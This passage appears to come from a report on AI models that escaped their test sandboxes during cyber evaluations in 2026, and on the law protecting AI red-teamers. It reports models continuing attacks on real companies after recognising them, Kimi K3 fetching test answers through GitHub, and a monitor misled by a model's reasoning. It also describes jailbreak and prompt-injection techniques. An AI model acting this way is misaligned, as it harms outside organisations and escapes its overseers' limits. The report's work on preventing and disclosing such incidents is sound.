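| Set stop conditions | Anthropic's prompts set no limits on where to search | Would have stopped some models some of the time |
| Notify those affected | Anthropic sent notices three days after it had identified the first three incidents | No prevention; earlier discovery would have brought earlier warnings |

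The most useful precaution is to check that the test network is isolated from the internet. It isn't in the table because ordinary penetration tests need it less, since human testers usually work on real networks and know it. Irregular's customers relied on the test network being closed, but neither Anthropic nor Irregular had checked every possible route to the internet. Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

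Someone can register a test's target domain the day after an engineer checks that it is free. Irregular now proposes to recheck names before each run. A name ending in ".test" would be a more durable solution, because internet standards reserve that ending for testing and no public website can use it. But it would be less realistic, because a model might recognise such a name and behave differently.

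When testers deliberately give an agent internet access, they can foresee some of the outside owners whose systems it might use. UK AISI could have asked GitHub beforehand whether agents could use its service, and on what terms. But GitHub can't consent to deception on behalf of the volunteers who maintain software there.

The runs in Anthropic's four incidents each lasted about 10 to 34 hours, long enough for someone supervising them live to step in. Irregular says real attacks are hard to tell from simulated ones because a hacking test fills its logs with suspicious activity. Irregular's usual turnaround of 48 to 72 hours leaves little time to read those logs.

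Anthropic later ran several monitors on the old transcripts. Its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour. Another monitor, designed to review a model's reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. In a test that is supposed to be offline, a simpler alarm would go off at any connection to an outside address, without anyone first having to interpret the model's reasoning.

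An alarm of this kind depends on tight settings. In a separate test of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, the evaluator had blocked most of the internet but left GitHub reachable for software maintenance, and the model used GitHub to fetch the answers. This gap in the network controls spoiled the test but didn't harm anyone outside it.

Evaluators need an external switch to stop a model, as well as an instruction telling it when to stop. The tester at the fictional Northmere bank stopped as soon as she saw real customers. Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that the company was real and continued anyway. Anthropic's reruns suggest that an explicit limit on authorisation would often have stopped that model, but Mythos 5 looks harder to stop with instructions. The January incident shows a more basic problem: a rule to stop is of little use to a model with no working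 way to end the task.

Anthropic has since asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to new practices, listed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Tests should have no internet access by default, and the evaluator should verify this before each evaluation. The evaluator should also first have the model try to escape the test environment under close supervision, and confirm that the exercise has a solution. Prompts should state limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims that may prove false. A monitor given the test's scope should end any run that goes outside it.

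These practices closely match the failures. They cover prevention and detection, but the published list does not include warning or compensating a bystander if both fail.

### What is a bystander owed afterwards?

In October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published guidance that goes further. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* recommends that organisations training or testing highly capable agents keep evidence of an incident, coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information with the public. It covers "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break its operator's limits. It also has a category for near-misses, as National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains, so an operator could learn from a failed attack like the one on the open-source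 project.

In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga objects that the agencies wrote for developers and left out the organisations that developers' agents attack. He points to long delays in later cases: OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after its agents had breached a government system, and a false tip that an Anthropic model sent to Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days. His company sells security services, and he overstates the omission, since one of the agencies' ten practices covers affected parties. But all ten are voluntary, so a bystander can't insist on any of them.

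An organisation that learns quickly that a model has taken its passwords can change them the same day, check for other intruders and save its logs before they expire. It can't do this if the tester waits until it has finished its own investigation. The first notice could therefore be short, giving the date, the system involved and a person to call, with the details to follow.

### Keeping a record of every run

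An evaluator may discover a fault months after a test, perhaps while working for a different customer. A commentary in SC Media proposes three contract terms for that situation.

The evaluator would keep a dated record of each run, listing the test environment's version and actual network access, the permitted targets, the model and its safeguards, whether customers shared the environment, and where to find the evidence. It would also have to notify a customer of any serious fault in an environment the customer's tests had used, even if the fault was found in someone else's test. The customer could then require the evaluator to check past runs against the faulty version and report which ones were affected.

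Suppose an evaluator tests a model for Tarn, the fictional developer, in March, using version 14 of its environment. In July, while testing a rival's model, the evaluator discovers that versions 12 to 16 had an open internet connection. It checks its records for the version used in Tarn's test and tells Tarn about the fault the same day, without revealing anything about the rival. Tarn asks it to check all their earlier work and learns that 3,000 runs used a faulty version. Tarn searches those transcripts for contact with real addresses, finds two break-ins and warns the owners. Without records of which version each test used, Tarn might not hear about the fault at all, or might have to guess which tests to search.

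The record has to show measured network access. A record copied from the test plan would have read "no internet" for all of Anthropic's incidents. With a measured record, Anthropic could have listed the exposed runs in July instead of inferring which ones to search, and it might have found the January incident a month earlier.

Irregular did warn other developers quickly. OpenAI received its notice two days after Anthropic contacted Irregular. The proposed terms would make prompt warning a duty, which matters most to small customers that an evaluator might be slower to contact. None of the terms would have prevented the first break-in. A record is also of limited use if the evaluator has deleted the transcripts it refers to, so the contract needs a retention period, with rules for storing any personal data the model has taken.

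### Irregular's explanation and its critics

Irregular attributes the clash of names to "human oversight". It says it disabled the faulty test, reviewed its logs, and made sure affected parties received notice. It plans to do more manual review and set up an internal team to challenge its security assumptions. It also wants to agree on each test's setup with customers in writing, arrange in advance how to share transcripts, and publish a paper on safer testing. Its co-founder Omer Nevo conceded in an interview for Calcalist's *We still have a lot to improve* that much work remained.

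CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents* noted that the company gave few details of its repairs. It also reported some security professionals' criticism that the companies involved had failed to design their test environments securely. Irregular replies in part that some tests need controlled internet access to be realistic, because real attackers have it. That may justify access in a test where both sides have agreed to it, but not in one described in its prompt as having no internet access.

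Irregular's account also conflicts with Anthropic's. Irregular says all the public disclosures stem from one issue in a single test scenario. Anthropic says its first three incidents each involved a different scenario, and neither the PyPI upload nor the wide scan depended on the shared company name. The accounts are consistent only if the common issue was the open internet connection, in which case more than one scenario was unsafe. Irregular could resolve this by publishing which tests had the connection and for how long.

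Irregular says it waited to publish until all relevant customers had commented publicly. Calcalist's article about Irregular's account mentions Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI, but Google did not confirm its case until 18 September. At least one affected customer therefore seems not to have commented publicly when Irregular said they all had.

Irregular stresses that it has no evidence of a breach of any customer's systems, but its customers are the AI developers, and the harm fell on other organisations. The real domain's weak security doesn't excuse the attack, just as an unlocked door wouldn't excuse a penetration tester who entered the wrong building.

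### Who is liable?

Anthropic says it is approaching the repairs as if it alone were responsible. It is committing to improve its own procedures, but it is not admitting legal liability. ComplexDiscovery notes that liability would depend on the facts, the applicable law and the contract terms, which are undisclosed. It adds that measures such as restricting network access are recognised good practice but not yet a settled legal standard for AI evaluations.

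The case against the evaluator is that it chose the name, built the environment and left it connected. The case against the developer is that it supplied a capable model without its usual safeguards, gave it a false description of its surroundings and didn't check the network. A court could reasonably find both careless. A liability clause like Northmere's, which divides the cost according to scope, would not have settled who should pay here, because none of Anthropic's four prompts stated which systems were in scope.

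The contract between the two sides can't normally remove a bystander's claim. Suppose a break-in costs a company $2 million and a court holds Tarn and its evaluator both responsible. In many legal systems, the company could recover the whole sum from either. If the contract limits what the evaluator owes Tarn to $300,000, and Tarn has paid the company in full, Tarn bears the remaining $1.7 million. If the company pursues only the evaluator, how much it recovers may depend on the evaluator's insurance. Irregular was reportedly valued at $450 million in September 2025, a tiny fraction of what its largest customers are worth. A developer that sends its most dangerous models to a small evaluator should therefore check that somebody can pay for an accident.

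On 12 November 2026, four nonprofit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites the Hugging Face attack and other incidents in which AI agents acted without human control. Irregular is not a defendant. CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* reports that the groups want the court to block further development of the most advanced models. Because the complaint seeks an injunction, even a victory would not decide how a developer and an evaluator should divide the cost of a break-in.

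A claim for damages would have to come from an organisation that a model attacked. Apart from Hugging Face, most of those organisations remain unnamed, perhaps in some cases because they asked to be. Neither Irregular's account nor Anthropic's first report mentions compensation. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm, Google confirms* reports Google's statement that it notified the authorities, but the outcome is not public. Any of the attacked organisations may have settled privately with a developer or with Irregular, or decided that a claim wasn't worth the cost.

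## What legal risks does an uninvited AI tester run?

The developers and evaluators behind the 2026 break-ins had contracts with each other. An uninvited tester has only the ordinary user terms, which often forbid the attack. In the United States, the most likely legal problem is a claim for breaking those terms, while a criminal charge for typing a jailbreak is very unlikely. The risk rises sharply if the tester reaches other people's data or gets around a technical block. If the testing involves sexual images of children, good intentions offer hardly any protection.

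### Is a jailbreak unauthorised access?

The main US anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986, makes it a crime to obtain information from a computer by intentionally accessing it without authorisation or by exceeding the access one has. The maximum sentence for a first offence is normally one year in prison, rising to five if, for example, the information is worth more than $5,000. A victim can also sue, but usually must show at least $5,000 of losses within a year.

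US courts long disagreed about whether people broke the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act if they had permission to use a computer but used it for a forbidden purpose. *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (2020) called the result a "complex and confusing legal landscape" for researchers who attack machine-learning systems.

The Supreme Court cleared up part of the confusion a year later in *Van Buren v. United States*. Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had taken money to look up a licence plate in a database that he was allowed to search only for police work. The Court held that he hadn't violated the CFAA, because he had a right to see the information whatever his reason. According to The Federal Docket's *DOJ releases updated charging policy* (2022), the ruling narrowed the law to people who reach data without any authorisation, such as hackers.

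The Court compared access to a gate that is either up or down. A person either can or cannot enter a computer and, once inside, either can or cannot enter a particular file, folder or database. But in a footnote the Court left open whether only a technical barrier can close the gate or a contract can too. This question matters for jailbreaks because developers forbid them in their terms and also train their models to refuse.

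There is a good argument that a jailbreak typed into one's own account passes the test. The developer has let the user into the chatbot and invited her to type whatever she likes. If the chatbot then explains how to make a nerve agent, it composes a new answer, so she hasn't opened a file that was closed to her. A term against jailbreaking limits how she may use her access, much as the police department's rule limited Van Buren. JOLT Digest discusses an earlier appeal ruling that supports the same conclusion under California's anti-hacking law. The court held that taking data by a method the terms prohibit doesn't violate that law if the taking itself is generally permitted.

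A counterargument is that the model's safeguards are the gate. Attackers have long broken into databases by typing commands into a website's search box, and it is no defence that anyone may use the box. A legal scholar argues in Lawfare that manipulating an AI system can likewise be a computer crime, but accepts that some manipulation may be protected speech or security research.

The comparison with a database fits some attacks well and others badly. In *Ignore Safety Directions. Violate the CFAA?*, Siva Kumar, Albert and Penney therefore examine different types of prompt injection, in which an attacker's input makes a model disregard its developer's instructions. If a prompt makes a chatbot reveal stored information, such as another customer's messages, the attacker has obtained something the developer kept from her. If it only makes the chatbot write text it would normally refuse to write,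 it is much harder to say which closed area she entered. For that reason, an ordinary jailbreak probably doesn't violate the CFAA, but the Supreme Court hasn't ruled on one.

Companies have already argued the opposite in court. In February 2025 OpenEvidence, which makes a chatbot for doctors, sued a competitor, Pathway Medical, for allegedly using prompts to extract the chatbot's hidden instructions, with claims that included a CFAA violation. OpenEvidence also accused Pathway of getting in with someone else's professional credentials, which would make the case stronger than one against a tester using her own account.

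Indirect prompt injection is even harder to classify. The attacker hides instructions in a web page or email, and somebody else's AI agent reads and follows them. Cornell Policy Review's *Ignore Prior Instructions* describes a payment link with full instructions for a $5,000 transaction, and hidden text with instructions for an agent to leak login details. The attacker may never log in to the victim's computer, so the question of whether access was authorised doesn't fit the facts well. A researcher who plants such text on a private page and sends only her own agent there takes little risk. If she leaves it on the open web and it makes a stranger's agent delete files, she may be liable under the CFAA's separate ban on intentionally damaging computers.

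Many testers now use agents to send their prompts, which raises the question of who is accessing the system. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over Comet, a browser whose agent shopped in customers' Amazon accounts without identifying itself as AI. In March 2026, a federal judge found that Amazon would probably succeed under the CFAA and ordered a preliminary injunction, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026).

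The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, vacated that order on 4 August. According to *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on the law of security research, the court treated the agent as a tool and held that the user who directs it is the one who accesses the site. A tester who sets an agent to try 10,000 jailbreaks is therefore probably as legally responsible for them as if she had typed each one. The court left Amazon's contract claims open.

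Many jailbreaks also contain lies. In the "Grandma jailbreak", the user asks a chatbot to play a late grandmother who used to recite dangerous instructions as bedtime stories. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) lists this kind of false input among research practices that raise questions under anti-fraud law. Federal fraud statutes generally require a scheme to get money or property by deception, so a made-up story like this is unlikely to violate them. Giving a false name to obtain free research credits would be much closer to fraud.

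### What the Justice Department has promised

In May 2022 the US Department of Justice told federal prosecutors to decline CFAA cases over good-faith security research. Its policy defines this as accessing a computer solely to test for, investigate or correct a security flaw or vulnerability (Department of Justice, 2022). The researcher must work in a way designed to avoid harm, and use the results mainly to make that type of device or online service, or its users, safer or more secure. The definition doesn't require the owner's permission, so the policy can protect an uninvited tester.

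Under the same policy, prosecutors won't charge most people who merely exceed what a contract lets them do on a computer, according to Jones Day's *Department of Justice Significantly Revises Policy on Charging CFAA Violations* (2022). This may matter more than the research exception to someone who only jailbreaks a chatbot, because it doesn't depend on her being a researcher.

The research exception fits some AI tests better than others. A tester who checks whether a chatbot leaks customers' messages is clearly looking for a security flaw. One who checks whether it gives worse mortgage advice to people with African names is looking for discrimination, which is harder to call a vulnerability. The definition mentions safety only when describing how the researcher must use the results. A test for weapon instructions falls between these cases, because the tester is trying to defeat a safeguard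 but the harm would occur outside the computer.

In April 2024 HackerOne asked the department for a charging policy to protect independent research on AI trustworthiness, according to the list of submissions in HackerOne's *Public Policy*. The request suggests that HackerOne didn't think the 2022 policy clearly covered such work. That same week the head of the department's computer crime section wrote to the Copyright Office to stress the value of research into AI trustworthiness and safety. His letter shows sympathy for bias testers, but prosecutors don't have to follow it as they would a charging policy.

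Even for ordinary security research, the policy binds only federal prosecutors. The law firm Jenner & Block notes on JD Supra that it doesn't affect civil CFAA claims, so an AI developer can still sue over conduct that the department has promised not to charge. State prosecutors can bring cases under their own anti-hacking laws. The department can also change its policy without asking Congress. It has archived the 2022 announcement with a warning that the content may be outdated. The policy may still be in force, but a tester should check the department's current manual before relying on it.

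### An exemption refused, with helpful reasons

Section 1201 of US copyright law, which Congress added in 1998, forbids getting around a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work. The software behind a chatbot may be such a work. A company can claim between $200 and $2,500 in damages for each act of circumvention without proving any loss. If each of 200 jailbreak prompts counted as a separate act, the damages would total between $40,000 and $500,000.

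Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can exempt certain uses on the advice of the Register of Copyrights. An existing exemption for good-faith security research covers lawfully acquired devices, and computers whose owner or operator has authorised the work. It is therefore little help to an uninvited tester of a model on the developer's servers. Its supporters also doubted that it covered tests for bias.

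In the round that ended in 2024, Jonathan Weiss petitioned for an exemption to research bias in generative AI. HackerOne and the Hacking Policy Council, an industry group, wanted the exemption to cover other harmful outputs too. Academic researchers, including Klyman, joined them. They named three kinds of barrier: accounts that a provider can revoke, limits on the number of prompts, and filters that block certain inputs. NTIA, the federal telecommunications agency that the Copyright Office must consult, supported enabling the research.

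Opponents from the film, software and disc-player industries replied that the proposal was far too broad. They pointed out that manufacturers were building AI into televisions and Blu-ray players, so an exemption for AI research might let people break the copy protection on discs. They also argued that the researchers hadn't shown they were circumventing anything, since someone who opens an account and logs in with her own password hasn't bypassed it.

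The Register agreed that the research was socially important and probably didn't infringe copyright, but recommended against the exemption. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) explains that the conduct described didn't appear to fall under section 1201. The obstacle for researchers was "contractual terms of service and their enforcement by the platforms", which the Office couldn't waive. It suggested that Congress might wish to act. Levy's *Copyright Office Rejects Hacking Exemption for AI Bias Research* reports that the Librarian accepted the recommendation.

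The researchers thus lost the exemption but got an official opinion that they probably hadn't needed one. Cohen, in *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers*, written as HackerOne's chief legal officer, said the ruling lessened their legal risk. Alger (2024), in *US Copyright Office states common AI research does not violate DMCA*, reported it in similar terms. (The DMCA is the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which created section 1201.)

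This reassurance is limited because the Register considered only AI systems that people use over the internet, and only the methods in the evidence before her. Her analysis does not cover a researcher who breaks the encryption on a model stored in a phone. A court can also disagree with the Register, and OpenEvidence's complaint a few months later included a section 1201 claim over prompts.

In the next round, now under way, the U.S. Copyright Office announced on 28 October 2026 that the Register intended to recommend renewing every existing exemption except one for repairing medical devices, so the security research exemption will probably continue until October 2030. The Office sorted the requests for new or wider exemptions into ten classes, but its overview, *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026), doesn't indicate whether any of them concerns AI research. Supporters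 have until 7 December 2026 to file evidence, and opponents until 22 February 2027. AI researchers who want to try again will need examples of tests that section 1201 itself prevented, because the last attempt failed for lack of such evidence.

### Breaking the terms of service

A tester who bypasses safeguards after agreeing to terms that forbid it has probably broken a contract. The developer may decide not to sue because she acted in good faith, but good faith isn't normally a defence.

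The dispute between LinkedIn and hiQ, a company that collected data from public LinkedIn profiles, shows that a defendant can have a strong defense under hacking law and still lose for breach of contract. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit found that collecting the data probably didn't violate the CFAA, because anyone could view the pages. Later that year the trial court found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and hiQ accepted a judgment of $500,000.

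A typical jailbreak researcher faces less legal risk than hiQ, which had built a business on the data. In most contract cases the developer must prove that the breach cost it money, and a few hundred refused prompts cost it very little. Bad publicity costs it more, but courts are reluctant to treat that loss as contract damages. X, formerly Twitter, sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate in 2023, claiming that the nonprofit had broken X's terms by collecting posts for critical reports, and that X had lost millions of dollars in advertising as a result. A federal judge dismissed the suit in 2024 as an attempt to punish the group for its speech, and X appealed. The group still had to pay for a defence, which many independent researchers couldn't afford.

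Losing the account is a more immediate worry. Researchers told the Copyright Office that this risk alone might deter people from testing if they need the same account for other work.

### Content that is illegal even in a test

Most of the text that a jailbreak produces is legal to possess in the United States. Sexual images of children are the main exception. Federal law prohibits computer-generated pictures that look like photographs of real children, as well as obscene drawings and other images, and it has no general exemption for testing. A narrow defence to possession protects someone who has fewer than three images and promptly destroys them or reports them to the police, but it doesn't cover producing them. The Justice Department's research policy doesn't protect testers here either, because it concerns only the CFAA.

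Even a conscientious tester can show that an image generator's safeguard against sexual images of children has failed only by producing such an image, which is a crime. A cautious alternative is to check separately whether the generator will make sexual images of adults and ordinary images of children, then infer whether it could combine them. This inference is weaker than a direct test, but it doesn't require anyone to create illegal material.

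In November 2025 the UK government proposed an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill that would let "authorised testers" check before release whether AI models can generate child sexual abuse images, according to BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing*. DIGIT reported that developers had also been unable to run such tests, because they could be criminally liable for creating and possessing the images. Ministers would choose the testers, and MLex's *AI developers to face new UK testing rules* (2025) gave the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that finds and removes such images online, as an example.

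The bill became law on 29 April 2026, but accounts differ on when its provisions take effect. Kingsley Napley's *Deepfakes to Deletion Orders* (2026), a law firm's briefing, gives 29 June 2026 for the whole Act. Dave (2026), in *What does the Crime and Policing Act 2026 mean for schools*, writes that the government will bring the parts into force on different dates. Whatever the start date, the amendment protects only testers whom ministers have designated, so an independent researcher without that designation can still be prosecuted. The Act also creates an offence aimed at AI models optimised to make abuse images, as the UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) factsheet explains, so keeping such a model for research is legally risky too.

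Saving weapon instructions carries a smaller but real risk in the UK, where it is an offence to collect information likely to be useful to a terrorist. A reasonable excuse is a defence, and the statute expressly includes academic research and journalism. A hobbyist who saves a chatbot's bomb-making instructions to use in an online argument would find it harder to rely on that defence.

### Countries that protect researchers by statute

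A few European countries have written a defence for security researchers into law, or plan to. Such a defence protects researchers more reliably than a prosecutor's policy because the government can't withdraw it without changing the law. None of the defences in the table was written with AI models in mind.

| Country | Status | Main conditions or limits | Would it cover AI flaws? |
|---|---|---|---|
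| Belgium | In force since 2023, revised in 2024 | No intent to harm; only necessary and proportionate steps; a first report to the owner and the national cybersecurity centre within 24 hours; no publication without the centre's consent | Data leaks, yes; jailbreaks, arguably; bias, doubtful |
| Portugal | Decree-Law 125/2025 | Sole aim of finding and reporting flaws; no improper profit; no disruption of services or tricking of people; prompt report; deletion of data | Much as in Belgium |
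| UK | Plans for a defence announced in December 2025; the Computer Misuse Act 1990 has no general one for researchers | Depend on what Parliament passes | Depends on the wording |
| Latvia | Draft, open for comment until 28 August 2026 | Only systems of regulated essential and important organisations; no disproportionate load or danger to the system | Only if the AI system belongs to such an organisation |

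In *A Safer Future for Security Research*, HackerOne welcomed the moves in Portugal and the UK as reducing a legal grey area. How much they help AI testers depends largely on what counts as a "vulnerability". EU cybersecurity law defines it as a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit, and its definition of a threat includes harm to people as well as to computers. A jailbreak that gives an attacker weapon instructions could fit this definition, but a chatbot that discriminates against users without any attacker involved is much harder to fit.

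Latvia's draft would forbid a researcher to use a flaw to check its impact, which would affect AI testers particularly badly. A tester can often recognise a flaw in ordinary software from the version number or code, but the only way to learn that a jailbreak works on a language model is to send it and read the answer. *Policy Pulse* objects more broadly that protection would depend on what happened to the system rather than on how carefully the researcher worked. If a fragile server crashed during a reasonable test, the researcher could lose the defence. The draft also leaves Latvia's criminal code unchanged and relies on an explanatory note that doesn't bind prosecutors or courts. In June, a month before the draft appeared, Latvian police opened criminal proceedings against the security expert Elvis Strazdiņš after he publicly analysed a breach at the state forestry company.

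These laws also protect researchers only in the country that passed them. A researcher in Brussels who attacks a chatbot in California may be safe from prosecution in Belgium and still face a lawsuit in California.

### One researcher, three steps

Suppose Ines, an independent researcher in Ohio, has an ordinary account with Tarn, the fictional developer from the nerve-agent test. Tarn has made no promise to researchers. On Monday she gets Tarn's chatbot to explain how to pick a lock, a request it should refuse. On Tuesday she finds a prompt that makes it show another customer's conversation. Tarn notices, suspends her account and emails her to stay away. On Wednesday she alters a login token, the data that tells Tarn's servers who is connecting, and gets back in to see whether the prompt still works.

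| Ines's action | CFAA | Justice Department policy | Section 1201 | Contract and other claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks the chatbot | Weak case | Charge very unlikely | Probably doesn't apply | Likely breach, small damages |
| Reads another customer's conversation | Strong case | Protects her if she was testing for flaws and limits the harm | Still doubtful | Privacy claims, possibly from the customer too |
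| Gets past the suspension | Very strong case | Good faith hard to show | Real risk, because she has bypassed a login | Clear breach, after a direct warning |

On Tuesday, Ines could argue that no gate was down, since the chatbot handed over the conversation when she asked. A jury rejected a similar defence from Andrew Auernheimer, who helped collect the email addresses of more than 100,000 iPad users from an AT&T website that gave them out without requiring a password. He received a 41-month prison sentence in 2013. An appeals court threw out the conviction a year later, but only because prosecutors had tried him in the wrong state. Auernheimer's group had passed the addresses to a journalist. Ines can instead stop at the first conversation, record the prompt that caused the leak and tell Tarn the same day, as the tester at Northmere bank did. If she collects 500 conversations to make the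 finding more impressive, she loses her best argument for the Justice Department's protection.

Going back in on Wednesday is legally riskier for Ines because Tarn has both told her to leave and blocked her. In a 2016 case between Facebook and Power Ventures, a company that gathered users' data from several social networks, the Ninth Circuit held that breaking a website's terms isn't enough by itself for CFAA liability. The court still held Power Ventures liable because it carried on after Facebook sent it a letter ordering it to stop and blocked its internet address. Ines reasonably wants to know whether Tarn has repaired the leak, but she can ask Tarn, or report the flaw to someone else who can press Tarn for an answer, without going back in.

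## What protection do AI companies promise good-faith testers?

A developer can remove much of the risk to an uninvited tester like Ines by promising not to sue or ban people who test in good faith. Several developers promise not to sue, but mostly to people who report ordinary security flaws, such as a hole in a login page. OpenAI has extended its promise to research on how its models behave, whereas Anthropic's disclosure policy does not cover adversarial testing of models. Explicit promises not to ban testers are hard to find.

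### The 2024 proposal

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor et al., March 2024), 23 researchers asked AI developers for two voluntary commitments. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in support.

The first commitment is a legal safe harbour. It uses the standard cybersecurity clause, including the waiver of conflicting terms of service, but extends it to every kind of output that a developer's usage policy forbids. A tester who got a chatbot to write hate speech would have the same protection as one who found a data leak.

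The second is a technical safe harbour. The developer would make all reasonable efforts not to penalise accounts used for good-faith research, even if the research might hurt the company. It would also offer suspended users an appeal and reinstate researchers it had wrongly penalised. In a post for the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech centre at Columbia University, eight of the authors add that limits on the number of prompts can obstruct research just as a suspension can.

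In return, testers would accept the usual duties of security researchers and keep a flaw's details confidential for an agreed period, typically 90 days. Under these rules, Ines could have appealed after Tarn suspended her, instead of altering a login token to get back in.

Both commitments depend on who decides whether a tester acted in good faith. Longpre and colleagues think it most important that the developer doesn't decide alone, since a company embarrassed by a finding has a motive to see bad faith. Under their legal safe harbour, a tester would have to be able to justify her conduct afterwards, in court if necessary. To protect testers' accounts, they suggest two kinds of independent review. A university or nonprofit could vouch for researchers in advance, give them access through its own keys and take responsibility for any misuse. The University of Michigan already plays a similar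 role for researchers who want Meta's social media data. Alternatively, an outside reviewer could hear appeals after a suspension.

### What seven developers offered in 2024

Longpre and colleagues also reviewed the policies of Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and OpenAI, and found that none offered full protection. Anthropic and Meta promised not to sue over security research, but each reserved the sole right to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith. Cohere allowed deliberate attacks on its models if testers reported the harmful outputs, but made no explicit legal promise.

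OpenAI came closest. In January 2024, after seeing an early draft of the proposal, it added "academic model safety research" to its safe harbour, though it was somewhat unclear which activities this covered.

The review found that only OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney had an appeals process that suspended researchers could use, and that only Google and Inflection gave users any reason when they blocked a request.

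At the White House in July 2023, many leading companies pledged to encourage outsiders to find and report flaws. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), a policy brief by six of the same authors, judged that the companies had kept this pledge unevenly. Some paid for reports of security flaws, but few strongly encouraged safety research or gave researchers concrete protection.

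### What the companies promise now

The table updates the review using the companies' own policies and, for Google and Meta, Future of Life Institute's *Bug Bounties for Model Vulnerabilities* (2025). Entries dated March 2024 come from Longpre and colleagues, and the policies may have changed since. A dash marks a term these sources don't give. Microsoft is missing because neither review covered it.

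| Developer | Legal promise | Account protection | Jailbreaks and harmful outputs | Appeal against suspension | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safe harbour for research that follows its policy (November 2025) | — | The safe harbour covers research on them, but the security bounty doesn't pay for them (November 2025) | Yes (March 2024) | Once OpenAI authorises release, which it aims to do within 90 days (November 2025) |
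| Anthropic | No legal action over security research that Anthropic alone judges to be in good faith (May 2026) | None stated (May 2026) | Outside the security policy (May 2026); separate bounty for universal biology jailbreaks (March 2026) | Yes (first half of 2026) | Security flaws: after written confirmation (May 2026). Jailbreaks in the biology bounty: only with consent (March 2026) |
| Google | None beyond security research (March 2024) | — | Abuse bounty accepts some prompt attacks but excludes jailbreaks (July 2025) | None found (March 2024) | — |
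| Meta | Security and privacy research only, at Meta's sole discretion (March 2024) | — | Bounty covers only privacy and security flaws (July 2025) | None found (March 2024) | — |
| xAI | None in its security notice (February 2026) | — | Testers send them to a safety address, outside the security bounty (February 2026) | — | — |

OpenAI promises to protect some testers even when it won't pay for their findings. Its security bounty excludes jailbreaks because they aren't separate bugs that the company can fix directly, and it sends testers to a feedback form instead. But the same policy promises safe harbour for "model issues research" that follows its rules, and the policy takes precedence over any other agreement that conflicts with it. This helps testers because the ordinary terms of use restrict the same work. The policy is weak on publication, since OpenAI only aims to give permission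 within 90 days, whereas Longpre and colleagues would let a tester publish when the agreed period ends.

Anthropic protects less of this work. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, last updated in February 2025, excludes "red-teaming, adversarial testing of our models". Its bounty rules of May 2026 also exclude jailbreaks. In both documents, Anthropic invites people to email it jailbreaks, but this invitation isn't a promise not to sue or ban them. A tester who reports a jailbreak may be admitting to a breach of the terms of service.

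Even for security flaws, Anthropic says it supports researchers' right to publish, but it asks them to wait for its written confirmation and sets no deadline for giving it. It does generally presume good faith if researchers follow the listed guidelines, and it applies the policy in force when they reported the flaw, so a later change can't remove their protection.

The security notice of xAI, which develops the Grok models, offers testers the least protection. Under its terms, they take part in the bounty at their own risk and can recover at most $200 in damages from the company.

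### HackerOne's standard promise

Companies can use existing safe harbor wording instead of writing their own. HackerOne launched its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor on 20 January 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *HackerOne launches Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor* (2026).

HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* defines good-faith research broadly enough to include the search for any "unintended outcome". A test for biased answers would therefore usually qualify, although it fits the Justice Department's definition badly. The AI company promises not to sue the tester, even for bypassing technical protections, and not to report her. If someone else brings a claim against her, the company will confirm her good faith only if she asks and it has the information.

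In exchange, the tester has to report her findings while the programme is active. She may lose protection if she causes unnecessary damage, takes sensitive data or copies the system to build a competing product.

HackerOne's text covers only systems that the adopting company owns or controls, which can leave AI testers partly unprotected. Suppose an online shop runs a customer-service chatbot on a model it rents from Tarn. If the shop adopts the text, a tester may attack the shop's own software and instructions. But every jailbreak she sends also reaches Tarn's model, which the shop can't authorise her to attack, so she needs a promise from Tarn too.

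The statement also contains nothing specific about suspensions. A company that has waived a term would find it awkward to ban someone for breaking it, but a tester who is banned anyway gets no right of appeal.

HackerOne agrees with Longpre and colleagues about good faith. Its guidance says that a company shouldn't decide unilaterally whether a tester acted in good faith, or withdraw protection afterwards because of a disagreement. Anthropic runs its bounties through HackerOne but leaves the decision to its own "sole determination".

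HackerOne switches on its older safe harbour for conventional security research by default in new programmes, but a company has to select the AI version itself. A badge then appears on the company's page so that testers can see it has done so. HackerOne's guidance lists the UK Ministry of Defence and General Motors among organisations with safe harbours. Neither that guidance nor the launch coverage names a major AI developer that has adopted the AI version, and the May 2026 record of Anthropic's bounty doesn't mark it as adopted. OpenAI runs its bounties on a rival platform, Bugcrowd, so it wouldn't display the badge, though it could copy the safe harbour's wording.

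### What the bounties pay for

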